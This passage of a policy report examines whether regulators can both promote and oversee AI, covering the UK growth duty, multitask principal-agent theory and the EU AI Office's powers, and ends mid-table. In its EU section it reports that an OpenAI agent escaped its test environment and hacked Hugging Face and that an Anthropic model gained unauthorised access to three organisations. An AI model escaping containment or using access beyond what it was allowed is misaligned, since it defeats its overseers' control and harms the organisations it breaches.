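The programme may still be less effective than it sounds. Regulators had already implemented or announced about half of their first 60 pledges before it began. In June 2026 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the departments in charge had no robust plan for cutting the cost of regulation (Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026)).

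### The letters to 19 regulators about AI

Ministers applied the same approach to AI on 28 January 2026. Liz Kendall, then technology minister, and Peter Kyle, then business minister, wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan by May. In the template for the letters, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), they suggested guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that can cope with products that change after approval, and access to anonymised or synthetic data. They also suggested sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, where useful.

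The UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists among the recipients the regulators of medicines, hospitals, aviation and workplace safety, but not Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act. No British regulator has the job of testing advanced models before release, so Britain has tried this design mostly in sectors that use AI.

Kendall and Kyle wrote that people will adopt AI only if they are confident that it is safe, and they asked for "safe" innovation throughout. But the annual report they requested is about how each regulator has enabled innovation and growth. They did not ask for a matching account of the harms it had prevented or the products it had refused. A regulator that wants a good review will put more effort into the results that ministers have asked to see.

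The letter invoked no legal power, and the Bank of England's reply shows how a well-established regulator can respond to such a request. Breeden and Woods (2026), two of the Bank's deputy governors, wrote on 1 April that most of the firms at its recent discussions saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Most also saw no case for the Bank or the PRA to create an AI sandbox, because the FCA already offered enough ways to test products. Breeden and Woods did not promise a sandbox, but they promised further work on managing the risks of AI models and, with AISI, on how advanced AI agents could affect financial stability. The reply was consistent with the ministers' request, which was for sandboxes only where beneficial, but the Bank kept its own view of what the industry needed.

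Other replies focused on clearer rules. The data protection regulator, ICO (2026), planned a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents. The rail and road regulator, ORR (2026), described regulatory clarity as one way to enable investment within the existing law. Clearer rules can help growth without lowering protection, which is what supporters of the growth duty hope for. But they don't address the hard cases, in which a regulator has to choose between growth and protection.

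### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The government announced the Regulating for Growth Bill in May 2026 and has described its contents, but has so far not given the wording of the new duty. Lord Clement-Jones told peers in June that they were still waiting for the text (Hansard). The July progress report called the Bill "upcoming", and in September the Treasury still described the Bill's powers as forthcoming, to be ready for use in 2027 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026).

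The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) contains the fullest description of the Bill, which would give leading regulators, including the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, a statutory mandate "to prioritise growth without undermining their important core functions". The government also promises that regulators will "continue to prioritise their core duties". A regulator cannot put both first when they conflict, so the Bill's effect depends heavily on its final wording. Ranking growth second would extend the financial regulators' model to workplace safety, but if the ranking is unclear, regulators may look to ministers to decide which comes first.

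The Bill would let ministers issue "strategic steers" that define what growth means for each regulator, and regulators would have to report on what they had done. Tailored guidance could help the many regulators that do not know how their department defines growth. But the steers would also weaken this design's main advantage, which is that Parliament sets the balance and ministers stay out of applying it. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the steers to raise concerns about regulators' operational independence and to be particularly controversial in the House of Lords.

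The Bill's other main part would let the government temporarily suspend or change laws so that businesses can test products on real customers. According to the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the government could then make the changes permanent if a trial shows the new approach is safe and effective. Clement-Jones feared this could become a "Henry VIII power grab". The government has promised strict safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights.

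One use would be an "AI Growth Lab" for products that current rules hold back. The July progress report says that the first labs would favour uses with the most strategic value to the country, including those that fit the government's priorities for domestic AI. Promotion would therefore influence which products get relaxed rules, and the national champion in the release-date example would be an obvious candidate. This need not make a trial unsafe, but the people who judge whether it succeeded should be free to fail a product that ministers have singled out as important.

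### What evidence would settle the dispute

Showing that a growth duty matters requires finding decisions that would have gone differently without it. Surveys of regulators are not enough, and neither is a list of rules relaxed after the duty began. The closest examples are Ofgem's investment decision and the PRA's Basel delay, but Ofgem called the duty only a contributing factor, and the PRA gave another good reason for waiting.

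A regulator could easily create a better record. Before considering growth, its staff could write down what they would do on safety grounds alone. The head would then apply the growth duty and record any change and the reason for it. On day 25, for example, the staff might recommend six more weeks of testing, and the head might allow a release to a few hundred vetted customers after two. The regulator could later publish both versions with dangerous details removed. It should also log every request from a minister, so that readers could tell whether the head was applying the statute or responding to a minister.

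Researchers could use a complete log to tell whether the duty had changed decisions, but to tell whether it had improved them, they would also have to follow the products that regulators cleared sooner and compare the benefits with any harm. If several years of records showed faster approvals with no more accidents, opponents would have much less reason to fear a growth duty. If the staff's recommendations nearly always matched the final decisions, the duty would be mostly symbolic. If regulators repeatedly cut short tests that later proved necessary, the case for a safety-only mandate would look much stronger.

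## Does sharing a roof with promotion weaken oversight?

A regulator with a growth duty must weigh safety against growth. In a ministry responsible for both, one minister makes that tradeoff. Reformers who want a safety-only mandate expect growth to take priority in either case, and they often blame lobbying. Economists also have a theory in which oversight suffers even if nobody lobbies and every official is honest.

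### Why effort moves to visible work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some better than others. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills have a reason to spend less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

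In a simple version with two tasks, the employer can measure task 1 imperfectly and cannot measure task 2 at all. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results on task 1. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate, α₁, is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task.
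- C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome one task becomes when the worker does more of the other.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the amount of error in the measurement of task 1.

The most important term is the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which is how much effort the worker takes away from the hidden task for each extra unit spent on the visible one. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 3 to the public when spent on investment deals and 5 when spent on safety. If each extra unit on deals displaces half a unit of safety work, the numerator is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so a small bonus for deals is worthwhile. If it displaces 0.8 of a unit, the numerator is 3 − 4 = −1, and any bonus does more harm than good. The denominator is always at least 1, so a noisy measure or a cautious worker makes the bonus smaller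 but cannot make a worthwhile bonus harmful.

The theory can apply to a ministry even though few civil servants earn a commission on investment deals. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argued that career prospects have much the same effect. Officials want promotion, re-election or a good job elsewhere, so they concentrate on whatever the people who judge them are watching. If one success is enough to show ability, an official may do best to put all their effort into one task and neglect the other.

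In ordinary times, promotion usually has more visible results than oversight, so oversight is more likely to be neglected. After a serious AI accident, promotion might be neglected instead, because everybody might be watching the safety testers and an ambitious official might avoid deals.

Holmstrom and Milgrom considered two ways to protect hidden work. The employer can stop rewarding the visible task. In their model, people do some work without a bonus, and workers on a flat wage are willing to divide that effort as the employer asks. Alternatively, the employer can give the tasks to different people and reward deal-makers generously, because they have no safety work to neglect. With two workers, the best arrangement in the model usually gives one worker all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest.

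That result depends on the strong assumptions that the employer can separate the tasks freely and that more work on one task always makes the other harder. If the tasks instead make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding the visible task also increases effort on the hidden one. This case is the formal counterpart of the argument that promoters and testers learn from each other.

In the model, defenders of a shared ministry would need to show that doing one task makes the other easier for officials, as when an investment official learns something about a developer's plans that saves the testers a week. Defenders often add that safe AI sells better, but that concerns how the results of the two tasks combine, and the formula has no term for that.

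### An office with 100 staff

A numerical example shows how the bias works when the reward is credit rather than money. An office has 100 staff, who either arrange AI investments or work to prevent accidents. The first person on either task adds 100 points of public value, the second adds 99, and so on, so the best split is 50 on each. The head of the office gets credit for all the value of the investment work but only a quarter of the value of the safety work.

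The head will move people to deals until the last deal-maker brings the head about as much credit as another safety worker would, which happens with 80 people on deals and 20 on safety. Moving one more person to safety would add 80 points for the public but only 20 for the head, who would lose the 21 points that person brought in on deals.

| Arrangement | Credit for safety work | Staff on deals | Staff on safety | Public value |
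|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head divides the staff | One quarter | 80 | 20 | 6,650 |
| Two heads, and the legislature fixes equal budgets | Makes no difference | 50 | 50 | 7,550 |
| Two heads, and one minister sets both budgets | One quarter | 80 | 20 | 6,650 |
| Two heads, one minister sets both budgets, and the safety head publishes what the tests find | Two thirds | 60 | 40 | 7,450 |

With one head, the public loses 900 points, or 12% of the total. The value of the safety work falls by more than half, while the value of the deals rises by 28%. An outsider who looked only at results that are easy to count would think the office was doing unusually well.

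Appointing a second head changes nothing if the minister divides the money and receives credit as unevenly as before. Tirole noticed a similar problem with state-owned companies. A government can restrain such a company by making it answer to both a generous spending ministry and a strict finance ministry. But a prime minister who regularly took over both ministries' decisions would "recreate the single principal situation".

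Who sets the testers' budget and decides their promotions therefore matters more than whether they work in a separate building. Two units inside one ministry could reach the 50–50 division if the legislature protected the safety unit's money, while a separate agency could end up with 20 staff if the minister controlled its grant.

The legislature does better in the table only because it happens to know the right division. Legislators also enjoy announcing investments, and may notice as little safety work as the minister does. They could also make the opposite mistake and be too cautious. If they put 80 people on safety and 20 on deals, public value would again be 6,650.

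The last row suggests a simpler remedy, which is to let the safety head publish what the testers find. Ministers then get more credit for safety work and more blame for neglecting it. In the example, this recovers 800 of the 900 lost points, though the two-thirds figure, like the others, is invented.

### Opposed advocates and divided regulators

A second body might also help the minister learn more. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) presents a theory of why organisations often rely on people who argue for one side, as courts do with prosecutors and defence lawyers. Tirole (1993), drawing on his work with Dewatripont, gives a simple version of the theory.

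Suppose that on day 25 of the release-date example the minister asks an investigator for advice. The investigator can look for evidence that an early release would bring large benefits, evidence that the model's safeguards fail, or both. If the investigator finds only evidence of benefits, the minister allows the release. If the investigator finds only evidence of danger, the minister delays it. If the investigator finds both or neither, the minister allows a limited trial. Each search takes effort and succeeds 60% of the time.

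Suppose also that the investigator gets credit only when the advice leads to a clear decision. Looking only for benefits gives a 60% chance of a clear decision. Looking for danger as well reduces the chance to 48%, because the two findings may cancel out. The investigator therefore stops after one search, and the minister hears only one side. Tirole shows that, whenever a search is more likely than not to succeed, rewards based only on the decision cannot persuade one person to look for both benefits and danger.

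Using two advocates solves the problem. Each looks for evidence on one side and earns a reward if the decision goes that way. If each search succeeds 60% of the time, each advocate wins 24% of the time, so the reward has to be a little over four times the cost of a search.

The model supports a separate AI regulator less than this may suggest, because its result holds only if the minister can reward people for the decision alone. If the minister can judge and reward the evidence itself, one neutral body will look for evidence on both sides. Outside experts can often tell whether testers tried hard to break an AI model's safeguards, even when the tests found nothing. A testing institute with a good scientific reputation may therefore have enough reason to look for evidence on both sides.

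Advocates may also hide what they find. If a developer tells an investment ministry that the developer's safeguards are weak, the ministry has a reason to keep quiet, and a safety body that discovers large medical benefits may not mention them. Tirole warns that this can lead to too many compromises, because one side conceals bad news while the other finds nothing. The simple model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone discloses all the evidence. It also assumes that the person in charge acts on that evidence, which is doubtful if the minister has already announced the champion's release date.

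In a related theoretical paper, *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) found that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can make capture by a company less harmful. A regulator that knows everything about a company has a lot of discretion, and can offer to overlook a lot in return for a favour, such as a well-paid job later. If two regulators each hold part of the information, each has less discretion and less to offer, so the government can keep them honest more easily.

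This works only if each regulator makes what Laffont and Martimort call "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever its private circumstances. The model also concerns regulators who divide the oversight of one company, whereas removing promotion from an overseer leaves a single overseer. The closest AI equivalent would be for one body to test an AI system for biological dangers and another to test it for cyber dangers. A developer that had befriended one group of testers would still have its system tested by the other, though somebody would have to combine the results.

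### What several goals did to American agencies

Biber follows Holmstrom and Milgrom in his general claim about hard-to-measure goals, which he tested mainly on the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told the service to manage the national forests for recreation, wildlife and water as well as timber, and a 1976 law made similar demands. For years afterwards the service continued to focus strongly on timber and was slow to collect information about the other goals. It had generally set land aside for other uses only where it was unsuitable for large-scale logging.

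Biber blames the service's hiring and training, not bad faith or incompetence. It recruited people with a similar professional outlook and taught them to share its view of the job. This worked well when timber was the main goal, but it left few staff with a reason to find better ways of measuring anything else. A ministry that hires investment specialists to make its country an AI leader could develop the same problem.

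Congress contributed to the problem by asking for higher timber sales when it set the service's budget, so some of the apparent neglect came from doing what Congress wanted. Biber acknowledges this, but thinks the service's own culture also mattered. The service's behaviour did not change much until the late 1980s and 1990s, after environmental groups went to court to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber production then fell sharply, and spending on wildlife research rose.

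Biber compares six remedies. The AI equivalents in the table are illustrations and do not come from Biber, who was writing in 2009.

| Remedy | American example | Main weakness | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature decides for itself | Only Congress can create or remove wilderness areas | Takes legislators' time | Parliament votes on which model capabilities to prohibit |
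| Split the agency | Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission | Somebody still has to coordinate the parts | A standalone regulator |
| Change the agency's culture | Agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects | Works best under outside pressure | A ministry must publish a safety assessment before it invests |
| Let another agency comment | Wildlife agencies advise on licences for dams | The deciding agency can ignore the advice | AISI advises a minister on a release |
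| Let another agency block decisions, with the president's support | The White House reviews new rules | The president has to enforce it | A unit under the prime minister can stop a release |
| Let another agency set binding limits, and let citizens sue | Protection of endangered species | Lawsuits and delay | Citizens can sue a minister who ignores the testers |

Biber doubts that splitting agencies will often work, because many goals depend on the same decision. Separate agencies for logging and recreation would still have to agree on what to do with the same hillside, and any body that settled their disputes would face the same conflict. Supporters of functional separation make the same point about promotion and oversight.

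Comments from outside agencies have had more effect than their weak legal force might suggest. In 1986 Congress required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses dams, to take wildlife agencies' comments more seriously. Biber reports a statistical study by the legal scholars J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, who found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to licences, and that this was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. The study did not account for lawsuits, which may explain part of the change. Still, it is useful evidence for proposals to leave AI decisions with a ministry that promotes AI but give the testers a formal right to be heard. However, Biber notes that agencies are often reluctant to criticise one another when doing so would hurt them politically.

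Giving separate agencies a veto, the strongest remedy, can go too far. In one case that Biber describes, several agencies could each block dredging that the Port of Oakland in California needed to expand. Each had a narrow goal, and years of environmental reviews and lawsuits left the matter unresolved. If separate AI bodies for security, privacy and safety could each stop a release, a harmless model might also wait for years.

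### Carrigan's test of mixed regulators

Individual cases cannot show how often mixed agencies fail. The Cato Institute lists three that Carrigan examined: the US offshore-drilling agency, the Federal Reserve, and the Japanese nuclear agency that both promoted and oversaw the industry. All three are famous because something went wrong, and people seldom study regulators that do two jobs well.

Carrigan's dissertation *Structured to Fail?* (2012), which became a book in 2017, therefore also used data on a broad set of US federal agencies. It compared how well agencies achieved their goals, using the White House budget office's ratings of federal programmes in the 2000s, made with the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Regulators with other significant functions did worse than agencies without that mix. Carrigan also used a survey of federal employees to examine whether staff in mixed agencies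 were less clear about their goals, which would help explain the gap.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it favours separation, but it falls short of showing that promotion weakens safety oversight. The other functions included tasks such as collecting revenue, which may interfere with regulation less than promotion does, or in different ways. Congress also does not assign functions at random. It may give several jobs to one agency because they are closely connected and difficult, and such an agency might perform poorly under any structure.

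The ratings have a weakness that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. The budget office could judge programmes most easily on measurable targets, so an agency that met its targets for issuing permits while missing a growing danger might have received a respectable score. If so, the ratings could understate the harm to oversight. The budget office also works for the president, so political preferences may have affected some scores.

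Carrigan warns against concluding that governments should always split mixed agencies. One agency with both jobs can sometimes do better than two separate ones, because jobs with conflicting goals may rely on work that needs close coordination. A firewall between the two groups inside one agency makes each group's goals clearer, but the agency can lose the benefits of contact between them.

Suppose the legislature assigns 50 of the office's 100 staff to each job, but the safety workers lose touch with the deal-makers and each becomes less useful. Separation still beats the single head's 80–20 division unless the safety workers lose more than about 24% of their value. Nobody has good figures of this kind for AI testers, so either side in the argument could be right about a particular ministry.

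Carrigan also found that politicians and the public can shape an agency's priorities whatever its structure. For example, the reorganisation that separated safety from leasing after the 2010 offshore oil spill could not remove the political demand for oil. If voters and ministers want AI companies to grow quickly, a new regulator will face that pressure too. A government that responds to an AI accident by splitting the responsible agency may therefore leave the cause of the failure in place.

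### Industry influence on AI policy

AI policy has its own small literature on capture. In 2024 Wei and colleagues published *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, based on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They described several channels:

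- **Agenda-setting**, in 15 of the 17 interviews: companies influence which problems policymakers discuss.
- **Advocacy**, in 13: companies lobby and make their case directly.
- **Academic capture**, in 10: companies influence research and researchers, for instance through funding.
- **Information management**, in 9: companies control what officials find out.
- **Cultural capture through status**, in 7: officials defer to people in the industry because they admire them.
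- **Media capture**, in 7: companies influence news coverage.

The list suggests that moving an overseer out of a promoting ministry would close only some of the routes by which companies influence it. Staff at a standalone regulator would read the same research and newspapers as ministry staff, and might admire the same engineers. Separation would do more to limit advocacy, because a company could no longer use one argument to seek both a grant and a lenient test from the same official. Wei and colleagues recommend, among other measures, building technical expertise in government, funding AI research independently and requiring more transparency, all of which a ministry could do without moving its overseer.

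The interviews record what informed people believed, and the counts show how many of them mentioned each channel of influence, not how much it changed policy. The study did not compare bodies that promote AI with bodies that only oversee it. It is better evidence about how companies try to influence AI policy than about whether organisational structure can stop them.

### What to look for in the AI bodies' own records

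The theory and the American evidence give good reason to expect some neglect of oversight when the same person is in charge of both oversight and promotion. They cannot show how much neglect to expect in AI, partly because AI oversight may be more visible than most accident prevention. Testers produce reports and can show a minister a model explaining how to attack a power station. Ministers may therefore give them more credit than they give foresters for protecting owls.

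Greater visibility also has a drawback. A body that wants to impress ministers with the number of models it has tested has a reason to run many shallow tests instead of a few demanding ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem can therefore arise inside a safety-only regulator too, because some of its tasks are easier to count than others.

The South Korean science ministry plans to spend far more on other AI work than on safety, which is consistent with a bias towards visible work. But budgets are easy to misread, because nobody knows what the right ratio of safety spending to other AI spending would be. Tracking the number of testers over several years would reveal more, as would checking whether the ministry moves them to other work when it needs people for an investment deal.

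The best test would compare decisions about similar models. An overseer that shares a roof with promotion will sometimes review models from a national champion and a foreign competitor that have similar test results. If it repeatedly asks the foreign company for six more weeks but lets the champion release on time, promotion is probably affecting oversight. If it treats both alike, and a standalone regulator elsewhere reaches similar decisions, sharing a roof probably matters less than reformers fear. Researchers could make this comparison only if overseers kept the same kind of log needed to test a growth duty. They would also have to account for legitimate reasons to treat the companies differently, such as better access to the champion's engineers.

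## Can the European Commission both fund AI and police it?

DG CONNECT, the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, both helps companies build and sell AI and polices the most capable models. Its EU AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine the developers of these models only since 2 August 2026, so its rules and budgets are still more informative than its record of decisions.

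### An office with two missions

The Commission created the European AI Office before lawmakers had formally adopted the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of DG CONNECT and subject to that department's annual management plan. Article 2 instructs the Office both to implement and enforce the Act and to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI" for the sake of competitiveness and growth. The Commission called the support tasks "additional", but did not specify which job takes priority when the two conflict or set rules to separate the staff who do them.

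The Office has no legal existence of its own. The AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act legally means the Commission.

Lucilla Sioli, who had run DG CONNECT's directorate for AI and digital industry, became the Office's first head in June 2024. The Office started with five units and later added one for health. It has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Judging by their names, two of the six units (AI Safety, and Regulation and Compliance) mainly do oversight, and the other four mainly support AI research and use.

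The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people just before the new powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). ABC News reported that 38 more people would join the AI Office to monitor companies (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

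The Office's operating money comes from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund largely meant to spread digital technology. The programme also pays the Office's contract staff. Money it spends on testing a dangerous model therefore can't be spent on getting businesses to use AI, and DG CONNECT has an interest in both.

### What the department invests in

DG CONNECT leads or helps to run several large investment programmes:

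- **AI factories** are supercomputing centres that serve start-ups and researchers. The EU and its member states planned to spend about €10 billion on them and related supercomputers between 2021 and 2027, and had chosen 19 sites by October 2025.
- **AI gigafactories** are much larger centres for training advanced models. In February 2025 the Commission planned four, with a €20 billion fund. By November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was describing seven, for about €30 billion, part of it private money.
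- **GenAI4EU** supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industries and the public sector, with almost €700 million.
- **Apply AI** is a strategy of October 2025 to increase the use of AI, especially by smaller companies, with about €1 billion.

A joint body of the EU and national governments runs the computing centres, and DG CONNECT represents the Commission on it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for DG CONNECT, is in charge of both the investment and the enforcement.

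If the national champion in the release-date example had trained its model in one of the gigafactories, DG CONNECT would have considerable prestige at stake in the release, because the gigafactories are supposed to show that Europe can build advanced models. Unlike a shareholder, it would not lose money if the release slipped.

### From an alert to a fine

The AI Act gives the Commission several powers over general-purpose models. The steps below usually happen in order, but an investigation can begin without an alert.

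| Step | What the Act allows | Who decides | Where promotion could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Art. 90) | Outside experts on the scientific panel warn of a concrete risk at EU level | The panel | The Commission chooses the panel's members and may decide not to act |
| Information request (Art. 91) | Demand documents and answers | The Commission | Choosing which companies to ask, and what |
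| Evaluation (Art. 92) | Test the model, or hire experts to do it, and demand access | The Commission, after consulting the AI Board of national representatives | Choosing when to test and how hard |
| Corrective measures (Art. 93) | Request fixes, or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The Commission | Accepting weak promises instead |
| Fine (Art. 101) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine | Reducing the fine or closing the case |

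The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the middle three steps. This can fix a problem quickly, but it also lets the company argue privately about jobs and investment.

Formally, "the Commission" means its 27 commissioners, who decide by majority. They can empower one commissioner to take more routine decisions, and that power can pass down to senior officials. The Act does not specify who signs at each step, so an official in DG CONNECT can send a simple request for information, while a recall or a large fine would normally go to all the commissioners.

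A proposal from the AI Safety unit would ordinarily pass through the head of the Office, the head of DG CONNECT and Virkkunen. All three are also responsible for promoting AI. The other commissioners might correct a bias in DG CONNECT, but they have interests of their own. A trade commissioner, for example, might worry about American retaliation for a fine.

The European Commission's powers are strong. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. Before it fines a developer, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose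 a fine, so a delay for political reasons would not necessarily end a case.

On day 25 of the release-date example, the relevant power would be Article 5 of the same regulation, which lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if the case is urgent, serious damage is a risk, and there appears to be an infringement. The EU has no general licence for such models, so the champion could release on day 30 unless the Commission acted. A promoter inside DG CONNECT could delay action past that date by asking for one more meeting, without overruling the testers.

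The regulation's independence rules do little about this. When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or money with an AI developer, and whether they had contracts with one in the previous year. It must also take into account earlier evaluations they did for the Commission. These are sensible protections against industry influence, but no rule stops DG CONNECT's investment staff from helping to choose the experts or seeing their draft results.

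### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Developers of the models with the greatest risks received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

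Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Some advanced developers did not get the security questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

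That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but bias would be hardest to see at this point in the process. A department that promotes AI will often talk most closely with the companies it works with, and if dialogue replaces formal requests, those companies face fewer legal obligations to answer. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so outsiders could not check whether this had happened.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, linked the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.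 The topics match those of the August requests, so the two sets of requests may be the same letters.

The Commission has also threatened stronger action. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had announced no recall or fine under these powers.

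Some politicians consider this too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively (高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

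But the slowness may have other causes. Four months is a short time for a legal investigation, and the Office has few testers. The law is also unclear, because the OpenAI agent escaped during pre-release testing, which the Act generally exempts. A standalone regulator applying the Act would face the same uncertainty.

The Commission has punished large technology companies under other laws. According to ABC News, it imposed billions of euros in fines in the week before AI enforcement began. However, these fines fell on the kind of company that Europe wants to depend on less. DG CONNECT is mainly interested in promoting European developers, so it could be strict with OpenAI and still go easy on a French or German company.

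### Why the Office is not an agency

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text that would have made the AI Office an independent EU body, with its own legal personality, an executive director and a management board drawn largely from national authorities. This Office would have been more independent than today's but much weaker. It would mainly have coordinated national authorities, given advice and monitored the most capable models, while national authorities imposed fines.

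During the final negotiations that year, the Commission offered to house the Office, arguing that this would complement its existing digital work. The offer had practical advantages. DG CONNECT already employed AI specialists and was starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A new agency would have needed a budget, a headquarters and a director before it could examine anything.

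EU law also limits the powers an agency can have. The *Meroni* judgments of 1958 concerned two Brussels bodies that managed subsidies for imported scrap metal on behalf of the Commission's predecessor. The Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to supervision, but not wide discretion to make policy.

The Court applied a more relaxed version of this rule in 2014. Britain had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling (betting that the price of a share or bond will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because EU law set out when ESMA could use it, whom ESMA had to consult and what it had to consider, and because courts could review its decisions.

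The two rulings make an AI agency harder to design but do not rule one out. ESMA already supervises credit-rating agencies directly, and in 2021 it fined Moody's €3.7 million over failures to manage conflicts of interest. An AI agency could probably demand documents, test models and fine a developer that refused access. It would be riskier to let the agency decide whether a danger to society is serious enough to justify a recall, because the Act's definition of systemic risk leaves much to judgment. Lawmakers would have to write much more detailed criteria or leave that decision to the Commission.

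In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared three designs: keeping the work inside the Commission, giving it to an agency, or combining a Commission department with one or more agencies at arm's length. They preferred the combination, which they thought would balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other two. They also noted that most EU agencies keep strong ties to a "parent" department. If DG CONNECT were the parent of an AI agency, the agency might inherit some of its promotional outlook.

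### The safeguards that exist

The table applies the six ingredients of independence to the Office.

| Ingredient | The AI Office's position |
|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The Commission picks the head from its officials and can move the head to another job |
| Budget | Mostly from a programme that also promotes AI |
| Staffing | DG CONNECT's officials, plus contract staff |
| Power to publish | The founding decision gives the Office no right to publish findings against the Commission's wishes |
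| Legal powers | Strong, but they belong to the Commission |
| Mandate | Enforcement and promotion |

The Office therefore does badly on every count except its legal powers. The Commission as a whole does have one protection that a national ministry lacks. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from governments, so a prime minister cannot legally order Virkkunen to spare a national champion, but this does not protect the testers from Virkkunen herself.

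Several advisory bodies are meant to make up for some of this. The most important is the scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts can send the Office formal alerts about dangerous models. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for two-year terms (era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026)). An alert records that someone outside DG CONNECT was worried, and the Office has to tell the AI Board what measures it takes in response. But the Commission doesn't have to take any measures, and it chooses the experts.

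The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, when developers' duties began, until the Commission gained its full powers a year later. But it appointed the panel about ten months into that year, so the panel had no members for most of the period it was supposed to cover.

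The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the Commission must consult it before evaluating a model. The representatives do not depend on DG CONNECT for their jobs, though the AI Office runs the Board's secretariat. But their governments also promote AI. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act while French and German developers were lobbying against such rules. Consulting the Board could therefore increase the influence of promotional interests on a case as easily as reduce it.

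The advisory forum includes companies, researchers and civil society, but it can only advise. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. He could bring an academic's independence, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes "innovation and adoption" in his role alongside testing. The same announcement describes a secure tool for whistleblowers in AI companies, a useful source of information that does not depend on a developer's goodwill. The Commission still decides what to do with that information.

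### The Digital Omnibus as a test

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the law that DG CONNECT was about to enforce. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, simplify other duties, and give the AI Office more power. Parliament and the national governments reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

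| Rule | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
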